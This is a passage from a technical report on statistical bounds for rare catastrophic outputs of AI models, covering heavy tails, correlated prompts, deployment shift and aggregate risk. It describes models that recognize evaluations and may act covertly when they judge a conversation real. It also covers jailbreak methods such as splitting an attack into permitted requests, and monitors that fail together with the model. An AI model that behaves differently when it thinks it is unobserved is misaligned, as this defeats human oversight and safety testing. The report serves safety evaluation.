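- Each model needs at least 500 scores in the part of the tail used for the estimate.
- The fitted distribution has to pass a goodness-of-fit test.
- The estimate has to stay nearly the same when the tail starts slightly higher or lower.
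- The difference in tail index has to exceed 0.10, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

The fourth rule ruled out a difference of 0.139 that appeared at only one of five starting points. None of the six pairs of models met all the requirements. This doesn't show that tail shapes are the same, because only one pair matched closely enough to compare. That pair differed by 0.095, and in simulations the protocol detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. Even an ordinary statistical test would need about 31,400 prompts per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size. The lab in the running example can't use the protocol at all, because its scores are all 0 or 1 and have no tail to fit.

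### From grades to consequences

Even a perfect estimate of the tail of graded scores wouldn't show how heavy-tailed the harm is, because that depends on how much harm each grade represents. If Ministral's slope of 1.12 continued beyond the top grade and each extra point of severity meant 10 times as much harm, the harm would have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.12. With the same grades, the exponent would be 3.7 if each point meant twice as much harm, and rare errors would hardly affect the average. If each point meant 100 times as much, the exponent would be 0.56 and the average would be infinite.

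The maximum score also hides differences among the worst outputs. Zhou prints three passages that Detoxify rated above 0.995: a fictional murder scene, an argument among passengers and a rant about a losing football team. If texts this different get nearly the same score, the score can't show how much worse one might be than another. Similarly, Wang says that *ERRORQUAKE*, with only eight grades above 0, can't support claims about the far end of the tail.

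Data on actual losses are better evidence, and they suggest that very heavy tails are common. The first four rows below are estimates from banking and insurance collected in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), and the last row is from *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022).

| Losses | Tail exponent | True average if the tail continues forever |
|---|---|---|
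| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | infinite |
| Bank operations, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | infinite for six of the eight |
| A French insurer's marine losses | about 0.9 | infinite |
| Fire losses at a Belgian reinsurance broker | about 1 | on the borderline |
| Cybercrime complaints | about 1.24 | finite |

Of the two exponents for cyber losses, only the higher one implies a finite average. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) supports the lower one, estimating infinite averages in most business sectors for losses from 2008 to 2020. The complaints data, which are mostly about fraud, support the higher one. The difference matters less to a lab than it might seem, because even with an exponent of 1.24, the largest 1 in 10,000 losses would account for about 17% of the average.

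No dataset can prove that an average is infinite, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges, and real losses have limits. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) caps the deaths from a war at the world's population, which makes the average finite. But with a limit that high, the average is still hard to measure. The paper's estimate of the true average for wars above a minimum size is up to almost three times the average in the historical record.

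The data on AI are much more limited. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates severity from 1 to 5. A 5 is worse than a 4, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad, so no one can calculate a tail exponent from these ratings.

Insurers would be the natural source of dollar figures. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't price it separately, and they urge insurers to build a shared incident database. They see signs that tails are getting heavier. The worst incidents have gone from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025, and more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect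 could cause losses at many companies at once. These signs are reasons for concern, but they don't show how losses are distributed. Trout and colleagues also expect loss data to become outdated quickly because, by their account, the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

The cyber figures are probably the closest available comparison, but they describe losses per incident, whereas a lab scores outputs, most of which lead to no incident. That difference affects how often losses occur more than it affects the tail exponent. If one output in a million led to an incident, and incident losses had an exponent of 0.7, the loss per output would have the same exponent and an infinite average. The rarity of incidents therefore doesn't guarantee that average harm per output is finite.

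### Capping the score

A lab can avoid an infinite or unmeasurable average by capping its scores. If the cap equals the catastrophic threshold, the lab loses nothing in its claim about catastrophe probability. An output scores at least a before capping exactly when it scores a afterward, so Markov's inequality gives

p ≤ E[min(X, a)] / a,

where min(X, a) is the smaller of the score and the threshold. The capped average is never higher than the original one, so this bound is never weaker than μ/a and can be much stronger.

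For the model with the billion-point outcome, a cap of 1,000 reduces the true average from 1,000.02 to 0.021. The Markov bound, which was uninformative without the cap, becomes about 1 in 48,000. For the model with an infinite average, the capped average is 0.158 and the bound is about 1 in 6,300, compared with an actual probability of 1 in 50,000. The lab still has to estimate the capped average from a sample, but it can use the upper limits in the previous section, which are valid for capped scores.

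The lab gives up any claim about the total amount of harm. From its 10,000 outputs, it could say that the average harm is probably at most 0.32 if it counts everything above 1,000 as 1,000. Without that condition, the bound would be too low for the billion-point model by a factor of more than 3,000. A bound on the chance of a catastrophe may be enough for a lab that wants to avoid all catastrophes, but an insurer that has to pay for them also needs to know the total harm.

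Raising the cap to include worse outcomes raises the upper limit on average harm in proportion. A 95% upper limit from 10,000 tests with no catastrophe is at least 0.0003 times the cap. If the score counted deaths and the cap were the world population of 8 billion, the lowest upper limit on the average would be about 2.4 million deaths per output, which is valid but too high to be useful.

### Reporting the worst tenth

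Another remedy is to publish the average of the worst tenth of outputs alongside the overall average. Zhou recommends this and cites earlier work in which models ranked differently by tail average than by average performance. The worst-5% average in *SHARP* is the same kind of statistic.

Knowing this average can tighten the Markov bound a little. If catastrophes make up no more than a tenth of outputs, they all fall within the worst tenth. Calling the average of that tenth T, the same reasoning as in Markov's inequality gives

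p ≤ 0.1 × T / a.

In Zhou's pilot, one model had an average toxicity of 0.0027 and a worst-tenth average of 0.0206. If these are the true averages, using the worst-tenth average lowers the bound on the chance of a toxicity score of at least 0.9 from 0.30% to 0.23%. It would not lower the bound for the lab in the running example, because only 2% of that lab's outputs score above 0. Those outputs are all in the worst tenth, so T is 0.2 and the bound is still 1 in 50,000.

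Tail averages are harder to estimate than overall averages. With 30,000 prompts per model, Zhou could show that three pairs of models had nearly equal overall averages, but could show that the averages of the worst tenth were nearly equal for only one pair, even with twice the tolerance. The tail average is also wrong if the sample misses the worst outcome. For the model with the billion-point outcome, the true average of the worst tenth is about 10,000, but a lab that ran 10,000 tests would usually miss that outcome and report 0.2.

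## Correlated prompts in the evaluation

Test prompts often come in groups of related prompts, called *prompt families*. A tester may reword one request 20 times, or fill a template with the names of 50 chemicals. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse most of the others.

Correlation between prompts doesn't affect Markov's inequality, which concerns a single output. It also doesn't bias the measured average, as long as the lab draws its prompt families at random. But it makes the measured average a less reliable estimate of the true average. The valid bounds from the lab's sample, such as 3.0 in 10,000 from counting catastrophes, assumed 10,000 independent tests, and 10,000 related tests provide less information.

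### The design effect

Suppose the lab's 10,000 outputs came from 100 independent families of 100 prompts each. Let v be the variance of one score and ρ the correlation between two scores from the same family. The variance of a family's total score is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A family of m outputs has m variances of v and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρv, so the total is

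mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent scores it would be mv. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that sample people in groups. Because the families are independent, the variance of the measured average grows by the same factor. Dividing the number of outputs, n, by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would carry as much information:

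n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it. If ρ is 0, the average score doesn't differ between families. If ρ is 1, all outputs in a family get the same score, so testing all of them gives no more information than testing one.

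With a correlation of 0.1, the lab's design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and its 10,000 outputs are worth about 917 independent ones. The same number of outputs would be worth much more if they came from more families:

| Families | Prompts in each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 99 |

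Adding prompts to existing families soon stops helping much. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a group of correlated outputs never provides more information than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 10 per family here. If the lab wrote 1,000 prompts for each of its 100 families, it would have 100,000 outputs to score, but its effective sample size would rise only from 917 to 991.

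Real correlations can be far higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates an average of about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, so the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error rose from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

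### Clean results from related prompts

The simplest way to adjust the lab's limit on p is to put the effective sample size into the formula for a clean result, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With an effective size of 917 instead of 10,000, the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. With complete correlation, the effective size is 100 and the limit is about 3%.

Kaur calls this substitution a first-order heuristic. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the limit depends on the chance of seeing no catastrophes, which depends on how they are spread across families.

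If a model has a catastrophe probability of 1 in 10,000 and every prompt is equally risky, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will produce no catastrophe. Now suppose that only one family in 1,000 is vulnerable, perhaps because its template uses a role-play that sometimes gets past the model's refusals, and that 10% of outputs in such a family are catastrophic. The overall probability is still 1 in 10,000, and the correlation is about 0.1. But the lab will see a catastrophe only if at least one of its 100 families is vulnerable, so the chance of seeing none rises to about 90%.

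A *beta-binomial model* deals with this directly. It gives each family its own catastrophe probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The overall catastrophe probability is α/(α + β), and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance that a family of m outputs contains no catastrophe is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1).

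For a correlation of 0.1, α + β must be 9. The lab then finds the value of p that gives a 5% chance that all 100 families would be clean. That value is 0.13%, less than half of the 0.33% calculated from the effective sample size.

The beta curve is an assumption too, though, and other distributions with the same correlation give different limits:

| Assumption about the lab's 100 families | 95% limit on p |
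|---|---|
| All 10,000 outputs independent | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,340 |
| Correlation of 0.1, best case | 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1, beta-binomial | 0.13%, or 1 in 765 |
| Correlation of 0.1, worst case | 0.30%, or 1 in 330 |
| Correlation of 0.1, effective sample size of 917 | 0.33%, or 1 in 307 |
| Any correlation | 3.0%, or 1 in 34 |

In the best case, nine tenths of the catastrophe probability is spread evenly over all families, and the rest comes from very rare families in which every output is catastrophic. The worst case is the role-play example, where most families are perfectly safe and about 10% of outputs in the others are catastrophic. A hundred tests of a vulnerable family will almost certainly expose it, so the lab learns that at most about 3% of families are vulnerable, which puts the catastrophe probability at no more than about 0.3%.

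To prove that no other distribution with the same p and ρ is worse, let θ be a family's catastrophe probability, so that its chance of a clean result is (1 − θ)^100. One parabola meets this curve at θ = 0 and is tangent to it at the vulnerable families' rate. The parabola is never below the curve, and its average depends only on the mean and variance of θ, which p and ρ determine. So none of these other distributions can have a higher chance of a clean result.

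The lab can't use its own data to choose among the middle rows of the table, because its sample contains no catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly they cluster. It could estimate the correlation among its 200 minor harms, but a template that reliably produces minor harms may be unrelated to the one that produces a weapon recipe.

The last row requires no estimate of ρ. A family is clean only if its first output is clean, so the chance of a clean family is at most 1 − p, whatever the correlation. The chance that 100 independent families are all clean is therefore at most (1 − p)^100, which gives the 3% limit. Without an estimate of ρ, the lab would need 10,000 independent families to bring the limit back to 0.03%.

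The original 0.03% limit does hold for the average catastrophe probability over the exact 10,000 prompts the lab used, if it ran each prompt separately so that the randomness in one reply didn't affect another. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The true average covers all the prompts the lab could have drawn, including those from families it never tried.

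### Clustered standard errors

For a margin of error around the average, the usual remedy is a *clustered standard error*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for any evaluation with related questions. The ordinary squared standard error is the variance of the scores divided by n. The clustered version adds

(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs from the same family,

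where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores and s̄ is the measured average. If relatives tend to be above or below average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. There is no need to choose a value for ρ, because the products measure the correlation in the sample.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44, a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which translates the same math questions into several languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times the ordinary one.

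The clustered standard error depends heavily on how the lab's 200 minor harms are spread across families. If all of them came from two families, in which every output scored 1, the clustered standard error would be 0.014, ten times the ordinary figure, and the 95% upper limit on the average would rise from 0.022 to 0.043. If each family had exactly two minor harms, the clustered standard error would be zero.

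Neither result gives a valid bound on the chance of a catastrophe. Dividing 0.043 by 1,000 gives about 1 in 23,000, which is still far too low because clustering can't account for a family the lab never sampled. A valid method is to average the scores within each family and apply the earlier betting bound to the 100 family averages. With the minor harms spread evenly, this gives an upper limit of about 29.5 on the true average and therefore about 3% on p, which matches the limit from counting clean families.

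Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, much like the beta-binomial.

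### New prompts or repeated answers

A lab can also create a family by sending the same prompt many times. The replies differ, but they are related because they share a prompt.

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. The *between-prompt variance*, V_b, measures how much prompts differ in their own average scores. The *within-prompt variance*, V_w, measures how much replies to the same prompt differ. If a lab sends each of n prompts K times, the variance of the measured average is

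(V_b + V_w/K) / n.

Repeats reduce only the within-prompt part. If the lab can afford T outputs in total, then n = T/K and the variance becomes

(K × V_b + V_w) / T.

This is smallest when K is 1, so the lab should use as many different prompts as it can and ask each one once. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different kind of measurement.

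In Miller's example, scores are yes/no and the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking every prompt twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but using the same number of replies to ask twice as many prompts once each cuts it by half. Repeats alone can never cut it by more than two thirds. Adding prompts is also a better way to find catastrophes, because 100 replies to one safe prompt don't show how the model would respond to a dangerous prompt that the lab never sent.

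Two studies show that repeating prompts gives less information than adding new ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Running every call three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new items until none were left and then varying the wording.

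There is some evidence in favor of repeating prompts. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) split a budget of 1,100 outputs between different coding tasks and repeated runs of the same task. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The gain comes from tasks on which repeated runs agree, because agreement shows that the results vary little from run to run. This is useful for a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, but repeats can't show how a model would handle prompts outside the list.

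Repeats are also necessary to assess individual prompts. Larsen found that a single reply puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, and recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 replies per prompt to estimate how often each prompt fails. A developer needs these estimates to find and fix dangerous prompts. One reply per prompt is enough to estimate the overall average, because the errors on individual prompts tend to cancel out.

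### What counts as one test

Readers can't make any of these adjustments unless a company states its *unit of analysis*, the thing it counts as one test. Claude 2's model card counted the prompts that drew a bad response (4 of 328) but not the bad responses themselves. With five responses per prompt, each of the four had between one and five bad ones, so the share of bad responses was between 4 and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.22%. According to Kaur, the card also mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which describes correlation within a prompt.

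Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives margins for the harm rate without a system prompt of 0.73 percentage points for that model and 0.16 points for Opus 5. If these are ordinary 95% margins, they correspond to about 3,600 independent replies for Fable 5.1 and 53,000 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 may have faced fewer prompts, or Anthropic may have calculated its margin differently. The results table doesn't give the unit of analysis behind the margins, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

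The same card is clearer about its new test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. With no harmful outputs, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate would range from 1.9%, if all 160 conversations were independent, to 17%, if each scenario counted as only one test.

*Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether models refer people with mental health symptoms to professional help, handles correlated prompts better than either card. It rewords each questionnaire item five times, averages the results within 42 symptom groups, and calculates its standard errors from those 42 averages. This method is valid for any correlation within the groups, since unrelated replies would produce group averages that are close together and therefore a small standard error. *Please Reach Out* calls the method conservative, but is mistaken that it assumes a correlation of 1 within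 each group.

Trials are easiest to miscount in adaptive red teaming, where an attacker uses each reply to plan the next prompt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes this way has run one trial, and that a second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Statistical methods that let each score depend on earlier ones don't solve this problem, because they assume a constant expected score and the attacker is trying to raise it.

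Anthropic's internal automated attacker, for example, is run eight times per model. In each run, it can make up to 400 calls to the model and rewind to an earlier point when the model blocks it. If eight independent runs of one attack all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate would be 31%, even though the model might have answered 3,200 calls.

Counting requests individually can also miss harm that comes from combining the replies. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and reported 11 candidate breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had split an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small utility. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. A grader who scored each of Fable 5.1's replies separately could reasonably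 have given them all a 0.

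## From one tested output to a whole deployment

The lab's argument still assumes that prompts in deployment resemble those in the test, and that the claim concerns a single output. To set sampling error aside, suppose the lab knew that its true average was 0.02. The probability of catastrophe on its test prompts would then be at most 1 in 50,000.

### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

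If no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the bound for the deployed model is

p ≤ wμ/a.

The proof compares two averages:

1. Sort all possible prompts into kinds. For each kind, let t be its share of test prompts, d its share of deployment prompts, and h the average harm score of the model's replies to it.

2. The true average in the test is the sum of t × h over all kinds. In deployment it is the sum of d × h, provided that the model answers a given prompt the same way in both settings.

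3. For every kind, d is at most w × t. Since h is never negative, the deployment average is at most the sum of w × t × h, which is wμ.

4. Markov's inequality, applied to the deployment average, gives wμ/a.

With w = 10, the lab's bound rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. A model's catastrophe rate can be as high as the new bound if all its harm is catastrophic and comes from a kind of prompt that is exactly 10 times as common in use as in testing. The same factor applies to bounds from counting, so 10,000 clean tests would support a limit of about 1 in 334 instead of 1 in 3,340.

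The number w can't be below 1, because the shares add up to 1 in both settings. A test full of dangerous requests therefore doesn't lower this bound by itself. It would if the lab also knew that catastrophes come only from dangerous requests and that these requests are, say, 100 times rarer in use than in the test.

The kinds of prompt also have to be narrow. Chemistry questions might make up 5% of prompts in both the test and deployment, but if the test has homework problems and users ask about nerve agents, the average harm within that kind differs and step 2 fails. There would be many narrow kinds, and a lab would struggle to estimate the share of each.

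Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but it doesn't give a value for w. It also doesn't measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

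Sometimes no useful w exists. Suppose a model causes minor harm in 2% of outputs and a catastrophe whenever a prompt arrives in a certain file format. One test prompt in a billion has this format, so the true average in the test is 0.020001, and 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss the problem. After the release, the company adds file uploads, and 1 prompt in 100 has the format, so the catastrophe probability p is now 1%. Here w is 10 million and the bound wμ/a is about 200, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. If the format is made rarer in the test and more common in use, p can get arbitrarily close to 1 without raising the test average. Kaur uses the same construction to show that a clean test places no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two sets of prompts.

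A lab can still say something if the unfamiliar prompts are few. Suppose they make up a share s of deployment, and every other kind is at most w times as common as in the test. Even if all the unfamiliar prompts led to catastrophe, they would add only s to the probability, so

p ≤ s + wμ/a.

### Attackers and selected outputs

Suppose that one deployment prompt in a million comes from an attacker using methods the test didn't cover, and that the other prompts match the test. The bound rises only slightly, from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 47,600. But a billion outputs would include 1,000 replies to attackers, and the lab's average doesn't limit how many of those are catastrophic.

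It is easier to limit an attacker who only repeats ordinary prompts and keeps the worst reply. This is a hostile use of *best-of-n selection*, in which someone draws n outputs and keeps the one that ranks highest on some score. Developers use it to get better answers, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that other researchers have used it for jailbreaking. They show that, with independent draws and no ties, the probability of keeping a particular output is

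Fⁿ − Gⁿ,

where F is the chance that a single draw ranks at or below that output and G is the chance that it ranks strictly below. The difference F − G is the output's original probability. Factoring gives

Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

The second bracket has n terms, none above 1, so selection makes an output at most n times as likely. The proof above also works for kinds of output, so w is at most n and the bound is nμ/a. An attacker who keeps the worst of 1,000 outputs has at most a 1 in 50 chance of getting a catastrophic one.

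The factor is close to n only for rare outputs. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, so selection can at most double the chance of the better one. But a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 50,000 becomes almost exactly 10 times as likely under best-of-10.

This limit fails once attackers write their own prompts. Kaur lists published attacks that put a refused request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. Attackers can also succeed by splitting an attack into permitted requests, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1 in 2026. Rewording and splitting both change the kind of prompt, so the number of attempts no longer limits w.

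Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) is a design for safer AI systems that relies on a known limit on w. It ranks actions from a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top share q. Each action is then at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so w is at most 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the institute where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. If people's actions averaged 0.02 on the lab's scale, each action by a quantilizer that used the top 1% would have at most a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe.

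The guarantee has the same weak points as the lab's bound. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that no guarantee is possible for a system that takes actions the base distribution never includes. It also shows that the guarantee depends on a limit on how good an action's unmeasured effects can be, which corresponds to a harm score with a minimum. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to estimate the expected cost. The ratios also multiply over a series of choices. If a disaster takes 10 steps and each becomes 10 times as likely, the whole sequence can become 10 billion times as likely.

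### Models that recognize a test

Prompts can also differ in ways that only the model detects. If something in a test conversation reveals that it is a test, then conversations without that clue are a separate kind of prompt, and the test may include very few of them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. The models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five yes/no questions about each. Given one transcript of each type, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and Anthropic has since released several successors to it.

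This kind of accuracy doesn't determine w. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it judges a conversation to be real, and it judges 50% of real conversations and 1% of tests to be real. Its catastrophe probability would be 50 times as high in real use as in the test, so a model that just met the lab's bound in the test would cause a catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 real outputs. If the model never mistook a test for real use, it would never misbehave in the test, and w would not be finite.

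Recognizing a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But the same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

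These findings can all be true, because recognizing a test and acting on it are different abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a simulation could also make a model behave worse, because its actions there have no consequences.

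A small average effect isn't very reassuring to a lab worried about catastrophes. A model could behave identically in 99.9% of conversations and still be far more dangerous in the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Declining seems right when the evaluator has no other evidence about how the model behaves in use.

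### A billion outputs

Now suppose that deployment prompts match the test exactly, but the model produces N outputs. Let K be the number of catastrophes among them. Expectations add up even when outputs depend on one another, so

E[K] = Np ≤ Nμ/a.

K is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it too. With a threshold of 1, it gives

P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K] ≤ Nμ/a.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is called the *union bound*. If N outputs are independent and each has probability p of being catastrophic, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares the bound with the exact chance for p = 1 in 50,000.

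| Outputs | Expected catastrophes | Union bound on at least one | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 1 billion | 20,000 | 100% | almost exactly 100% |

A bound of 1 in 50,000 is consistent with about 20,000 catastrophes in a billion outputs. If a shift in prompts also raised the rate tenfold, the figure would be 200,000.

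To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a billion outputs below 1%, the lab would need μ/a to be 1 in 100 billion. On the lab's harm scale, that is a true average of 0.00000001, or one minor harm in 100 million outputs and no worse harms. Assuming the outputs are independent would relax this requirement by only about 0.5%.

### Failures that arrive together

The outputs of a deployed model aren't independent, because every copy has the same weights. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on one copy, it works on all of them. The three cases below all have an overall catastrophe probability of 1 in 50,000 per output, but they lead to very different outcomes over a billion outputs.

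| Cause of catastrophes | Chance of at least one | Expected number | Number if any occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | almost exactly 100% | 20,000 | about 20,000 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw that affects 1 output in 500 | 1% | 20,000 | about 2 million |
| 1 in 50,000 chance of a shared flaw that affects every output | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 | 1 billion |

When outputs share a flaw, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than the formula for independent outputs gives. But the expected number of catastrophes stays the same, so they have to come in larger groups. Markov's inequality applies here too. The chance of m or more catastrophes is at most 20,000/m, and the last row reaches this limit exactly.

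Large groups are worse partly because they leave less time to react. Suppose the company serves a million outputs a day and needs one day to notice a catastrophe and withdraw the model. It would expect about 20 catastrophes that day if failures were independent, and about 2,000 if the model had the flaw in the second row.

Shared flaws also weaken backup systems. If a model produces a catastrophic output once in 50,000 times and a separate monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those, only 1 output in 50 million is catastrophic and missed. But if the lab measured the monitor's miss rate on ordinary harmful outputs, and the prompts that make the model fail usually make the monitor fail too, the true rate could be close to 1 in 50,000.

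Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about 3 times in a trillion. If the failures aren't independent, the rate could exceed 1 in a million. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

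*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that different versions of a program can fail together partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail too. The same could happen with an AI model and its monitor, particularly if they learned from similar data. The software experiments don't show how strong the effect would be for AI.

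### What other industries tolerate

Aviation sets its limits with the whole fleet in mind. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, applies the limit mentioned earlier, about 1 in a billion per flight hour, to each failure condition that could destroy an aircraft. The limit is higher for less severe failures, at about 1 in 10 million for hazardous ones and 1 in 100,000 for major ones. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest limit by dividing one accident per 10 million hours among 100 possible causes, which uses the union bound in reverse to get 1 in a billion for each cause.

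Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a failure rate of 1 in a billion per hour means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A model that produces a billion outputs would have the same 10% chance of at least one catastrophe if the probability per output were 1 in 10 billion. The lab's bound is 200,000 times that probability.

Other fields use very different figures. The train requirement in the table below comes from Littlewood and Strigini, the nuclear one from *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, and the last two from Owhadi and colleagues. Their formula for structures depends on the type of structure, its design life and the number of people at risk. The table applies it to a bridge with a 100-year life and 1,000 people at risk.

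| System | Highest acceptable probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 in 1 trillion | hour |
| Aircraft, one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | flight hour |
| Protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant | 1 in 1,000 | demand |
| Bridge, failure from any cause | 1 in 200,000 | design life |
| Cancer from exposure to a substance, US environmental law | 1 in 1 million | lifetime |

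The nuclear figure looks lax only because of its unit. A protection system is needed only after something else has gone wrong, so its failure alone doesn't cause an accident. An AI company could similarly set separate limits for its model and its monitor, but it would need evidence that the two don't fail together.

The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it generally considers a numerical analysis alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. A chatbot whose replies reach the user without passing through a monitor would have trouble meeting a similar single-failure rule.

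### Why testing can't establish such low probabilities

By the rule of three, a lab would need about 300 billion independent clean tests to support the claim that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 100 billion per output. That is 300 tests for every output in the deployment. The lab's 10,000 clean tests support a chance of catastrophe below 1% for only the next 33 outputs.

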